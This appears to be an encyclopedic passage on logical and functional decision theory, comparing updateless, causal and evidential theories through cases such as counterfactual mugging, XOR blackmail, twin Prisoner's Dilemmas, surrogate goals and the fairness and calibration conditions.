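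In ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, this method does not work. The payoffs (5, 1) and (1, 5) each add up to the largest available total, so neither can change without making somebody worse off. Any rescaling that keeps the structure of the game must therefore leave both fixed, which leaves every other payoff fixed too. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the players can overcome this if an outsider will take bets on the result, much as an insurer does. Safe improvements then exist in almost any game in which the players' payoffs do not always add up to the same total.

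Players may also disagree about which improvement to choose. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this problem for programs that can read each other's code. In the paper's example, two assistants must schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the reverse is true of the second, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, nobody meets and both people get 0. Each assistant might insist on its own person's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way.

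DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that make their usual demands but can renegotiate if these clash. Each program lists the outcomes it would accept instead, depending on what the other program would accept, and the programs choose from the outcomes on both lists. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, players have no reason to avoid programs that guarantee each player at least her worst payoff from any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, this payoff is 1 each, which the players can get by meeting in the third slot. In the Chicken table, this guarantee would replace a crash at −9 each with at least 1 each.

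A player can safely agree to this much because it gives the other side no more than the least he could get from an efficient deal, so he has little reason to hold out for it. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may still fail to get anything better than this guarantee. The result therefore limits the damage from a collision but does not settle who gets the larger share. It requires each player to be certain that her willingness to renegotiate will not make the other tougher, and to choose the more flexible program when she expects to do equally well with either.

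The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda applies the same idea to threats. An agent could adopt a surrogate goal, such as keeping a sculpture intact, and give in to threats against the sculpture as readily as to threats against the things it really values. A blackmailer would then have no reason to prefer threatening those things. If he threatened the sculpture and carried out the threat after the agent refused, only the sculpture would be damaged. Unlike a policy of refusal, a surrogate goal is not meant to reduce the number of threats or how much the agent concedes.

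The agenda also warns that agents might make higher demands if they know that a collision will do less harm, just as insured people may take more risks. The other side would then have a reason not to take part. Surrogate goals may also work only if an agent adopts them before making other commitments about how it will bargain. An agent that rushed to bind itself against any change in its goals could rule out surrogate goals.

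None of these improvements requires LDT. As with FairBot, CDT agents would have the same reasons to use them if they could sign a binding agreement or submit programs before the game. An LDT agent might reach a similar arrangement without signing anything if the other agent could predict her well enough. But she would still need to know which arrangement the other agent expected her to keep.

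## How it differs from other updateless theories

LDT departs from standard theory in two ways. It changes what an agent takes her choice to influence, and it has her evaluate her options without using what she has observed. Many discussions treat these as a single change, but an agent can accept either without the other. For example, she can choose her policy by the beliefs she held before an observation and still count only what the policy would cause. The two drivers who each commit to daring and then crash are updateless, but they could crash this way without following LDT.

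### Two questions and six theories

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories along two dimensions. The first is whether an agent treats her choice as evidence, as a cause, or as the output of an algorithm that may also run elsewhere. The second is whether she is "updateful", meaning that she chooses an act in light of everything she has seen, or updateless. The combinations make six theories. The table shows the choice each theory recommends in Newcomb's problem, in the version of that problem where the agent can see that both boxes are full, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin with the same source code.

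| Theory | How the agent evaluates an option | Opaque boxes | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act and on what she has seen | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervenes on the act, given what she has seen | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | As CDT, but in a graph with logical arrows | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the policy alone | One box | One box | Cooperate |
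| Updateless CDT | Intervenes on the policy | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | As updateless CDT, but in a graph with logical arrows | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the advice depends only on whether the agent is updateless, while in the prisoner's dilemma against a twin it depends only on whether she restricts herself to physical causes. In Newcomb's original problem, where the box is opaque, a CDT agent will take one box if she either becomes updateless or drops the restriction to physical causes, so you can't tell from one-boxing there which change a person has accepted.

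Updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem but defects against a twin in the prisoner's dilemma. Both choices follow from considering only what a policy causes. The agent's policy causes the prediction, because the predictor studies her, but it has no physical effect on a twin who merely runs the same code. She therefore treats the twin's move as fixed and defects. Ignoring her observations makes no difference, because she has observed nothing that her policy could respond to.

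The agent has also observed nothing useful when she faces the opaque boxes. Updateless CDT takes one box in that case only because she chooses a policy, which, unlike her act, already existed when the predictor studied her. So "updateless" covers two steps in this classification: choosing a policy and leaving one's observations out of the evaluation. With transparent boxes, an agent needs both steps to act as she would have bound herself to act in advance.

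Updateless EDT agrees with FDT in every column, and it is much easier to apply. An agent needs only statistics about how people with various policies have fared. For CDT she would need something like a randomized trial that assigned acts to similar people, and for updateless CDT a trial that assigned policies. Nobody knows what experiment would supply the probabilities for FDT. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to differ only in problems like the smoking lesion, which some philosophers think nobody has properly defined. Accepting this would be a large concession for LDT's supporters, because the lesion was one of their main reasons for rejecting EDT.

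Being updateless does remove another well-known embarrassment for EDT. In XOR blackmail, which Barnett discusses in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, a philosophy thesis, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor who knows the truth writes to her. He explains that he has sent the letter because exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay him $1,000, or she has termites and will not pay. An agent who follows EDT pays, since paying is excellent news about her house. But her policy has no bearing on the termites. If *t* is the chance that she has them, the policies have these expected losses:

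- paying: $1,000,000*t* + $1,000(1 − *t*)
- refusing: $1,000,000*t*

Someone who would pay gets the letter when her house is free of termites, and someone who would refuse gets it when her house is infested. Updateless EDT compares the two policies before the letter arrives, when neither is evidence of termites, and refuses to pay, as does FDT.

### Counterfactual mugging

In the transparent-box problem, an agent who would leave the $1,000 usually collects $1 million. In 2009, Vladimir Nesov devised a harsher test that he called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor explains the rules and asks for the money.

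Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The predictor does not have to be perfect. If she is equally reliable about payers and refusers, paying is the better policy whenever she is right more than 50.5% of the time.

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and Dai's updateless theory give different answers here. In the original timeless theory, the agent chooses the output of her algorithm, as in LDT, but first updates on what she has seen. Once she has learned that the coin landed tails, she gives the $10,000 a probability of zero, so paying only costs her $100. The timeless theory is therefore close to updateful FDT in the table, although MacDermott and colleagues know of no earlier version of updateful FDT. Dai's agent does not update before evaluating her policies, so she pays. FDT, which Yudkowsky later developed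 with Soares, gives the same answer as Dai's theory.

Updateless CDT also pays, because the predictor studies the agent and her policy therefore causes the prediction. So, like the transparent boxes, this problem tests only whether an agent should care about a possibility she knows did not happen. Paying is easier to accept in Parfit's hitchhiker, where the agent has been rescued, than in this problem, where she gets nothing in return, now or later.

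Barnett defends paying against two objections. One is that a swindler could keep tossing the coin until it landed tails and then ask for the money. But then a policy of paying would never earn the prize, so an updateless agent who knew about the trick would refuse. The other is that a world in which the coin landed heads should not matter to someone who knows that it landed tails. Barnett accepts that this is counterintuitive and finds no compelling argument for paying in this case alone. The thesis relies instead on the hitchhiker, who can give a credible promise only if she will later set aside the fact that she is already safe.

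That argument shows that ignoring an observation can be useful, but not that an agent should ignore observations in every case. Someone might want to pay the driver but not the mugger. LDT doesn't allow this, because it evaluates both decisions by the same average.

### Acts and policies

The first version of Dai's theory was updateless but still compared single outputs, and in 2010 he found a problem it could not handle. A predictor copies an agent and tells one copy it is number 1 and the other it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and otherwise both get nothing.

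Copy 1 considers what would follow if its algorithm answered A on being told "1".

- It may conclude that copy 2 would also answer A. By symmetry, answering B would mean that copy 2 answered B. Both options then look worthless, although $10 is available.
- It may conclude that copy 2 would answer B. By symmetry, answering B would mean that copy 2 answered A. Both options then look worth $10, and it takes A to break the tie. Copy 2 reasons the same way and takes A too, so they get nothing.

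Dai fixed this by having each copy ignore its number at first and compare complete rules for answering both "1" and "2". Two of the four possible rules give different answers to the two numbers. Both copies break the tie between those two rules in the same way, say by choosing "A if 1, B if 2". Each copy then looks at its number, gives the answer the rule assigns to it, and gets $10.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out both versions. Let E be a complete history of how the world might run, and U(E) its utility. The original algorithm receives an input X and picks the output Y that maximizes

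Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

where M is the probability of E if the algorithm were to answer X with Y. The revised algorithm picks the rule *f* that maximizes

Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

and only then applies *f* to its input. Dai calls M a "mathematical intuition" and does not explain how it works, so it hides the same difficulty as the triangle in LDT's formula. A lopsided M could rescue the original algorithm. If M took it for granted that copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B, each copy would see that it should play its part. But then whoever wrote M would already have solved the problem.

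The repair is this simple only because the copies share code and preferences. Two agents with different code might order the options differently, particularly if the predictor had labelled the options with a spade and a club instead of 1 and 2. Choosing policies lets an agent coordinate with copies of herself, but she cannot use it to work out which convention an agent with different code will follow.

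The same distinction matters in games where the players have different roles. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and her clone in which chance makes one of them a guard and the other an inmate. Each learns her role before moving. The payoffs slightly favour the guard, but defection still dominates for both.

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
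|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | inmate 3, guard 4 | inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | inmate 5, guard −4 | inmate −1, guard 0 |

In the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly use, an agent intervenes on her algorithm's output for her own observations. The outputs for "you are a guard" and "you are an inmate" are separate nodes in the graph, and neither is downstream of the other. The guard therefore treats the inmate's move as fixed and defects, and the inmate does the same. Adding a shared computation above both nodes would not help, because an intervention on a node cuts the arrows that run into it.

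An agent who compares policies before learning her role, with an even chance of each, would see the following.

| Policy | Payoff as guard | Payoff as inmate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both roles | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Cooperate only as guard | −4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Cooperate only as inmate | 6 | −5 | 0.5 |
| Defect in both roles | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

She would want to become an agent who always cooperates, not one who follows that formula. This is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who criticize CDT because its followers would want to abandon it. But a commenter pointed out that they prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, and the essay's author agreed that this version avoids the problem. The argument therefore works against the simplified formula but not against LDT in general.

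Updateless agents do not automatically endorse the decision theory they follow. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study when agents keep their properties over time. Löb's theorem was an obstacle to earlier attempts to prove such stability for agents that must find a proof before acting. *Understanding Trust* sketches some basic positive results for agents that maximize expected utility, including several updateless kinds.

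### Policy-based CDT

The remaining theories try to keep most of LDT's advice without some of its stranger commitments. Barnett's proposal, policy-based CDT, keeps ordinary causation. An agent considers each available act *a*, supposes that she is the kind of agent who takes *a* in this problem, and works out what her being that kind of agent would cause. In symbols, she maximizes

Σ P(o | do(policy = *a*)) × U(o)

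over the outcomes *o*. Every node in her graph stands for a physical event, so she can use Pearl's methods and never has to suppose that an algorithm gives an output it does not give.

This is a form of updateless CDT, but it does not always defect against a twin. Whether it does depends on when the policy begins. Barnett takes the policy to be the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's way of deciding, which for an artificial agent is its original source code. Soares and Fallenstein had argued that an updateless agent who considers only causal effects would give in to retro blackmail. Barnett replies that the original code caused both the researcher's copy and the agent's present behaviour, so an agent who intervenes on that code will make itself unable to pay.

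Two versions of the twin's problem show what the theory gives up.

- A professor writes a precise decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build an agent that runs it. The writing on the whiteboard is the earliest implementation of both policies, so each agent treats the other's move as an effect of its own policy and cooperates.
- The professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory". The two students work separately and happen to produce the same algorithm. Each agent's policy now begins with its own student's design, which has no effect on the other student, so both agents defect.

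FDT recommends cooperating both times. The pairs of agents could be identical line for line, and could know it, yet on Barnett's theory they cooperate or defect depending on what somebody once wrote on a whiteboard. Barnett would answer that the second pair match only by luck, since one student could easily have preferred another theory. With the twins' payoffs from earlier, though, defecting for that reason leaves each agent $999,000 worse off than if both had cooperated. Like the alien calculator, this case shows what LDT gains from its logical counterfactuals.

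The theory also differs from LDT in how it treats events from before the agent's policy began. A follower ignores what she has learned about events between the start of her policy and her act, but not what she knows about earlier events. If the mugger tossed the coin before anyone wrote the agent's code, the agent seems free to consider the result and refuse to pay. An LDT agent pays whenever her prior leaves the result uncertain, no matter when the coin was tossed.

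Barnett identifies a human's policy with some collection of neurons, but admits that the line between the policy and the things that merely influence it looks "worryingly arbitrary". If the smoking lesion counted as part of the policy, the theory would imply that people should give up smoking.

Barnett also gives a useful warning about the argument from precommitment. In Greaves' Gym, a membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Anyone who filled in a form last year gets $100 off, and the agent cannot remember whether she did. If *p* is her probability that she did, joining is worth

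$50*p* − $50(1 − *p*) = $100*p* − $50

so she should join only if *p* is at least a half. Filling in the form and then joining was the best plan, but that does not mean she should now behave as though she had filled it in. The gym gives its discount to people who sent a form, whereas Parfit's driver responds to what the hitchhiker is going to do. Acting as if one had made a commitment pays only when somebody responds to the disposition itself. Policy-based CDT handles the gym correctly because it distinguishes policies only by the act now in question and leaves the form as an uncertain fact.

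### CDT for an agent who may be a simulation

CDT might not need any revision if the predictor makes her forecast by simulating the agent. An agent looking at the boxes could then be the simulation, and if she is, her choice really does cause the predictor to fill box B. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine how far this reasoning can go. Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the original. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 in the first case and loses $1,000 in the second, so it is worth

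0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

more than two-boxing by CDT's own standard.

With a fallible predictor, the agent has to decide how likely she is to be the simulation. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, fills the box at random after heads, and simulates the agent after tails. The predictor is then right 75% of the time. The real agent faces the boxes either way, and her simulation also faces them after tails. "Halfers" hold that facing the boxes gives the agent no evidence about the coin, so she has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. "Thirders" count the three possible positions equally, so she has a 1/3 chance.

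With $1,000,000 at stake, both views lead to one-boxing, but with a smaller prize they can lead to different choices. If box B might contain $2,500, one-boxing is the better policy, since it earns $1,875 on average and two-boxing earns $1,625. A thirder who follows CDT calculates that one-boxing gains 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $167, and takes one box. A halfer who follows CDT calculates 1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000, or −$125, and takes both. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed that when an agent is linked to her surroundings only through exact copies, thirding and CDT together always permit the ex ante optimal policy.

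Cooper and colleagues extend this to looser links between agents. In one example, an indecisive twin cooperates with probability 1/6 if the agent is certain to defect and 5/6 if she is certain to cooperate, and the probability follows a particular curve when she is uncertain. The agent can represent this twin as running three simulations of her, then doing what the majority do with probability 5/6 and the opposite otherwise. The twin doesn't actually run these simulations; the agent only forms the beliefs she would have if it did.

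The idea works well for counterfactual mugging. An agent who seems to see tails might be in a simulation that the predictor runs after the coin lands heads, to decide whether to award the prize. If she thinks this as likely as not, paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, the same $4,950 that an updateless agent calculates. She still takes her evidence into account, but it leaves her unsure that the coin really landed tails.

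The approach has the advantage over LDT that the agent only has to ask what her act would cause. However, she has to take seriously the possibility that she exists inside somebody else's prediction, even when the predictor has merely thought hard about her. She also has to want the original agent to have the money, because a simulation that cared only about itself would gain nothing from a full box. The approach also requires the other party's behaviour to vary continuously with the agent's probability of choosing each act, which rules out a predictor who leaves the box empty for anyone not completely certain to take one box. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some discontinuous cases, no reasonable beliefs about one's own location would make CDT agree with the ex ante optimal policy. Even where the method works, CDT may allow other policies besides the optimal one.

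The approach differs from LDT when an agent can tell which copy she is. Suppose twins with the same code have different numbers on their doors, and each knows the other's number. An LDT agent still cooperates, because the numbers don't affect the reasoning. A CDT agent who is sure that she is not her twin defects. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she should perhaps treat anything that behaves exactly as she does as a copy of herself. This would restore cooperation, but her "uncertainty" about where she is would then have little to do with what she can see.

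### Resolute choice

McClennen's resolute choice keeps causation and ordinary beliefs but changes what counts as a reason. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* calls a plan rationally choosable if an agent would rationally pick it from all the available plans, supposing she could pick a whole plan at once, and rationally implementable if she could rationally do what it prescribes at every step. For a hitchhiker who follows CDT, promising and then paying is choosable but not implementable. A "sophisticated" planner foresees this and gives up on the plan. A resolute planner holds that having adopted a good plan is itself a reason to carry it out, so she pays.

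Resolute choice is simpler than LDT and closer to how people think about promises, but like the advice to commit early, it works only if the agent has actually made a plan. Under resolute choice, someone who faces counterfactual mugging without having considered it before can therefore keep her $100, while under LDT she should pay.

Under either theory, an agent's steadiness helps her only if other people can detect it. Barnett illustrates this with a story of Parfit's, in which an armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The robber would probably kill them all even if he got the gold, since they could report his car's number plate. The man takes a drug that makes him visibly insane for a while, so threats stop working and the robber has less to fear from him as a witness. Without the drug, a perfectly steady agent might have refused to open the safe and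 let the robber escape without reporting him. But the robber cannot tell what policy an agent follows, so Barnett concludes that even a follower of policy-based CDT should take the drug.

### Letting hypotheses bargain

An updateless agent who pays the mugger relies heavily on her starting beliefs. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a writer known as SMK have proposed a looser attitude called open-minded updatelessness, which lets an agent revise those beliefs when she becomes aware of possibilities she had never considered. Suppose it had never occurred to her that a mugger might toss a coin until it landed tails. A strictly updateless agent keeps using beliefs that omit this possibility, and pays. An open-minded one asks how likely she would have thought the trick if she had known of it, and might refuse. She isn't bound by her early ignorance, but her commitments are less firm because a new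 idea can reopen them.

*Geometric UDT* (updateless decision theory) turns some of this into an explicit rule. The agent divides her prior into separate hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation. If they cannot agree, she falls back on the updateful policy, which does what looks best after each observation. Otherwise she picks the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback, as in the Nash bargaining solution. The theory is called "geometric" because of this product. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains that maximizing a product selects the same option as maximizing the geometric mean, which is a root of the product.

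Suppose that "heads" and "tails" are two such hypotheses in counterfactual mugging. The updateful policy is to refuse to pay, which gains nothing under either hypothesis. A policy of paying gains $10,000 under heads but loses $100 under tails. Because paying does worse than refusing under tails, the agent keeps her money. Now suppose a second mugger offers the reverse deal on the same toss, asking for $100 after heads and giving $10,000 after tails to anyone who would have paid after heads. Paying both muggers gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, which is better than refusing under both hypotheses, so the agent pays. An ordinary updateless agent would pay whether there was one mugger or two.

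The rule allows an agent to make sacrifices for possibilities that did not happen, as long as she would have come out ahead in each of the worlds she treats separately. Someone who would pay Parfit's driver but not the mugger may find this attractive, although refusing the mugger means passing up a bet worth $4,950 on average. *Geometric UDT* traces the dispute to whether an agent should always maximize her explicit estimate of expected utility, or may prefer an action that she knows is better by her true values, even though she does not yet know what those values are.

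Her behavior then depends largely on how she divides her prior into hypotheses. If she puts everything into a single hypothesis, she becomes an ordinary updateless agent and pays the lone mugger. If she gives every possible fact its own hypothesis, she does what an updateful agent would do unless some other policy is at least as good under every hypothesis.

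## Whether it describes an ideal policy or a way to find one

An agent can agree that the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility on her prior and still not know how to find it. Philosophers therefore distinguish a criterion of rightness, which defines a correct choice, from a decision procedure, a series of steps for reaching one. In chess, the rule about checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thought only about that rule would usually lose, so she relies on advice such as "don't bring your queen out early" and "a rook is worth more than a bishop".

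LDT might be a criterion of rightness, an idealized procedure, or an algorithm that a real person or machine could run. An idealized procedure gives exact steps that would lead someone with unlimited time and memory to the correct choice. An argument that supports LDT in one of these roles may not support it in another.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe FDT in ways that fit both a criterion for an ideal policy and a method for finding one. They call it "the normative principle for action", which suggests a criterion. But they also define a rational agent as one who follows a procedure that determines which of its own outputs would be best, and they count "practical feasibility" among the theory's merits.

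Some of LDT's supporters have since said that they care mainly about the criterion. The word "functional" fits this reading because a mathematical function pairs inputs with outputs and leaves out the steps in between. An FDT agent can cooperate with anyone whose choices match FDT's in the relevant problems, however the other agent reaches them. These supporters still think algorithms are worth writing, because trying to write them has often revealed what a criterion implies in a particular problem.

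### CDT as a standard and as a method

CDT can also serve as either a criterion or a procedure. As a criterion, it counts an act as right if the act would cause the best results. As a procedure, an agent following it deliberates by estimating what each of her acts would cause. Someone can accept the criterion and reject the procedure. For example, by the causal criterion, Parfit's hitchhiker would do best in the desert to become someone who doesn't deliberate by CDT, since this would cause the driver to rescue her.

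Philosophers call a criterion self-effacing when, by its own standard, people should not use it as a procedure. Utilitarianism may be self-effacing, because a person who constantly calculates total welfare may alienate others and do less good. Few philosophers think this shows that utilitarianism is false, so a causal decision theorist can ask why self-effacement should refute CDT.

She can also agree with LDT's supporters on many engineering questions. If she is building two robots that will play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, she should build them to cooperate, because her design causes both moves. She disagrees with LDT only about whether each robot chooses rationally.

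LDT's supporters answer that CDT recommends an ugly replacement for itself. Suppose a voter follows CDT's advice and rewrites her decision procedure on her twentieth birthday. LDT's supporters expect her to coordinate afterwards with friends whose views on voting grew closer to hers that summer, but not with friends who came to think like her during childhood. The date of the rewriting seems a poor reason to treat the two groups differently. A causal decision theorist can reply that the voter has no reason to coordinate with either group, because her rewriting does not cause any of her friends to vote unless they notice the change and respond to it.

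The dispute is then about which defect is worse. CDT does not always recommend itself, and LDT sometimes recommends an act that the agent knows will leave her worse off, as in Bomb. The hitchhiker case shows that no theory can avoid both defects for an agent who cares only about her life and her money. If the theory recommends keeping the $1,000 in the city, she will wish in the desert that she followed another theory. If it recommends paying, she knowingly makes herself poorer. Perhaps no criterion can meet every condition people want it to meet, just as Arrow's theorem shows that no ranked voting system meets a certain list of reasonable conditions.

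### An ideal procedure that nobody could run

Soares and Fallenstein want an idealized procedure that would take a description of a world and an agent within it, and identify the best choice open to that agent. They accept that nobody could run it, but they want it because they think that someone who cannot define the best decision even in theory is not ready to design shortcuts for finding it in practice. Similarly, no computer can search every possible continuation of a chess game, but such a search defines perfect play, and we can understand a chess program's shortcuts as attempts to approximate it.

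Their most complete attempt is a procedure that searches for proofs. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, it tries each policy in turn, looking for a proof that the outcome would follow if the agent's program chose that policy. It selects the first policy for which it finds such a proof.

In the retro blackmail case, the outcomes are losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. The procedure starts with the best outcome, losing nothing. It finds no proof that paying leads to that outcome, because an agent who pays attracts the blackmail. It does find a proof that refusing leads to it, because the researcher's copy of the code would refuse too, so he would never release the virus. The procedure therefore selects refusal.

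To check whether a proof of any length exists, the procedure would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program will ever stop. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because the procedure only has to define the best policy. One of the more serious faults is that when chance affects the outcome, there may be no policy that provably leads to any particular result, and the procedure then returns whichever policy comes first on its list.

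Being better at predicting can also leave an agent worse off. In a game devised by Vladimir Slepnev, a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human knows this and writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee it and write 1. The agent does so and gets $1, but it would have been harder to exploit if it were worse at predicting the human.

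The procedure can misjudge even a trivial program. Suppose a program always outputs "low", which pays 1, although "medium" would pay 2 and "high" would pay 3. The program provably never outputs "medium", so in ordinary logic "if it outputs 'medium', it gets 3" is true. The procedure may therefore name "medium" as the program's best choice. If arithmetic is consistent, the procedure avoids this mistake when it evaluates itself, for the same reason as the agent that takes any banknote it can prove it will not take. But a criterion of rightness should apply to anyone's choices, and this procedure is reliable only about its own.

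### Whether the theories compete

Critics of FDT argue that its supporters have changed the subject. When Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT does better, they usually mean that people who follow it would earn more on average over repeated problems. That is a claim about which procedure to follow, whereas philosophers who defend CDT and EDT are mostly evaluating single acts. On this view, the theories are not in competition.

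The critics add that FDT is a poor candidate for the best procedure. Which procedure serves a person best depends on her surroundings, and if mobs burned followers of FDT at the stake, she would do better with almost any other. Human brains also couldn't carry out the calculations of FDT, CDT or EDT from moment to moment. People rely on rough habits instead, and the ones that work best may not resemble any of the three theories.

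One way to reconcile the theories is to separate three subjects.

| Subject | What it looks for | What it takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of action | The best act in a given situation | What the act leads to |
| Theory of policy | The best rule for acting, when others may read or predict it | Also how others respond to the rule |
| Theory of agents | The best physical system to build | Also the time, memory and energy that the system uses |

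CDT is a theory of action, and updateless LDT is a theory of policy. The most extreme form of a theory of agents treats an agent as a string of bits in a computer's memory and looks for the string that would earn the most reward over its lifetime. The answer depends heavily on the computer, since the best string for one machine may do nothing on another.

Some defenders of updateless theories reject this division. Their case depends on how one defines a decision problem and the best policy.

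### Where the best policy wins by definition

There is a class of problems in which nobody can do better than the ex ante optimal policy. Suppose a problem comes with a probability P(s) for each state *s* of the world, and with a payoff u(π, s) for an agent who has policy π in that state. The value of a policy is then

V(π) = Σ P(s) × u(π, s)

and the ex ante optimal policy is whichever one makes V largest. No agent can beat it on this measure, for the same reason that no runner can finish ahead of the winner.

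Game theorists can draw many such problems as a tree for a single player, with chance deciding some of the branches. A predictor who simulates the agent becomes an extra point in the tree where she moves without being able to tell that the decision isn't the real one. The ex ante optimal policy is the best strategy for the whole tree. An agent who follows CDT in effect also requires her strategy to be the best one from each later point. Dropping this requirement leaves more strategies to choose from, so it can never lower the highest attainable V.

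This gives a precise meaning to the claim that LDT agents earn more, if LDT's suppositions about the agent's output yield the payoffs u(π, s). It does not show that V is the right measure, because a causal decision theorist evaluates an act using the probabilities the agent has when she acts.

### The fairness condition

In the formula for V, the agent's payoff depends on nothing about her except what she does or would do. This is the fairness condition, which Yudkowsky and Soares rely on when they deny that Newcomb's problem is rigged. They reason that an agent has some control over what she chooses, even if she has none over which procedure she runs.

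Many situations break the condition. The mob that burns followers of FDT punishes them for how they think. CliqueBot defects against a program that differs from it only by a comment in the code. FairBot is a borderline case, because it responds to what it can prove about its opponent. It may defect against a program that would have cooperated if that program's code is too complex for it to analyse.

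The most common unfairness comes from the time and energy that thinking takes. Suppose an offer expires after one minute, and two agents would both accept it, but one of them needs two minutes to work this out. Their policies are the same under the formula, yet only one of them gets anything. Real agents always use some time and energy to decide, so no real problem is perfectly fair.

Fairness also does not ensure that one policy does best everywhere. Imagine that some of Newcomb's predictors are contrarians who put the million in box B only for people who will take both boxes. A contrarian responds purely to behaviour, so the problem is fair. Suppose that neither kind of predictor ever makes a mistake, that the agent cannot tell them apart, and that she meets the ordinary kind with probability *p*. Her expected earnings are

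- from one-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000
- from two-boxing: (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is better only if *p* is above 50.05%. As with programs that read each other's code, the best choice depends on which opponents the agent expects to meet.

Critics have complained that the claim to do best in fair problems means little if nobody can define a fair problem. The formula for V defines fair problems, but it also makes the claim a truism, because anyone who agrees to judge an agent by the average payoff of her policy has already agreed that the policy with the highest average is best.

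### Putting an agent into a problem

Textbooks usually describe a decision as a single moment in which an agent has certain beliefs, preferences and options. We can call this a decision point. Those beliefs, preferences and options are enough to determine what EDT recommends, and what CDT recommends if the beliefs include beliefs about causes.

Some defenders of updateless theories think that the description of a decision problem should also explain how the agent came to face it. They define a decision problem as a process that can take any decision procedure as input. The process calls the procedure at one or more decision points and ends with a history of what happened and a utility. It may query the procedure about hypothetical situations but may not inspect its code, so the definition builds in the fairness condition.

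The transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem fits this definition well. The predictor works out what the procedure would choose on seeing both boxes full and fills box B accordingly. The agent then uses the same procedure to choose, given the boxes she actually sees.

The smoking lesion does not fit nearly as well. Suppose half the population has the lesion and everybody follows CDT. Then everybody smokes, and half of smokers have the lesion, the same share as in the whole population. But the agent is told that smoking is a sign of having the lesion. If others decide as she does, this is false. If they decide differently, it may be true of them, but she has no reason to apply it to herself.

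A problem is calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs it gives the agent match what happens when the agent uses that procedure. The usual smoking lesion problem is not calibrated for CDT. Defenders of this approach think it is unfair to give an agent false beliefs and then blame her theory for the result. They also think we should not normally criticize a theory for how its followers would act in situations they could never be in.

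This last point applies even to a variant of the transparent boxes in which the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing box B *empty*. The ex ante optimal policy is to take both boxes if they are full, and to take only the empty box if box B is empty. If the predictor is perfect, agents with this policy always find box B full, so they never have to leave $1,000 behind and get nothing, which would look absurd. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, they get $1,001,000 in 99% of cases and nothing in the rest, an average of $990,990. Agents who would take the $1,000 when box B is empty average $11,000.

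David Lewis would not have accepted calibration as a requirement, because he wanted decision theory to advise people who are somewhat irrational, at least in their beliefs about themselves. Defenders of calibration reply that a designer has no reason to build such flaws into an agent. They concede that real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances, perhaps for a long time. A more realistic theory would have to replace calibration with an account of what an agent can learn.

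### What an agent should believe inside a hypothetical question

The predictor can ask what the procedure would do on seeing two full boxes even if no full boxes exist. The calibration requirement has two versions that treat such questions differently. The looser version allows them and requires the agent's beliefs to be right only about worlds in which the observation is real. The stricter version requires her beliefs to be right across all the occasions on which anyone consults the procedure, including hypothetical ones.

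Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent would take both boxes if she saw that they were full. The predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty. The agent's procedure therefore considers two full boxes only once, when the predictor works out what she would do. Under the stricter version, an agent who seems to see two full boxes ought to be certain that they are imaginary. Even though she uses all her evidence, she then has the same reason to leave the $1,000 as a CDT agent who thinks she may be a simulation.

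The stricter version thus supports theories that update. It is also subject to the dispute between halfers and thirders about how to count the occasions. The looser version allows more kinds of problem, including ones where a predictor imagines the agent seeing something false. If we accept the looser version and judge procedures by their average results, the updateless procedure is best in every calibrated problem. It is not obvious which version to prefer, and it may always be possible to restate a problem from one form in the other.

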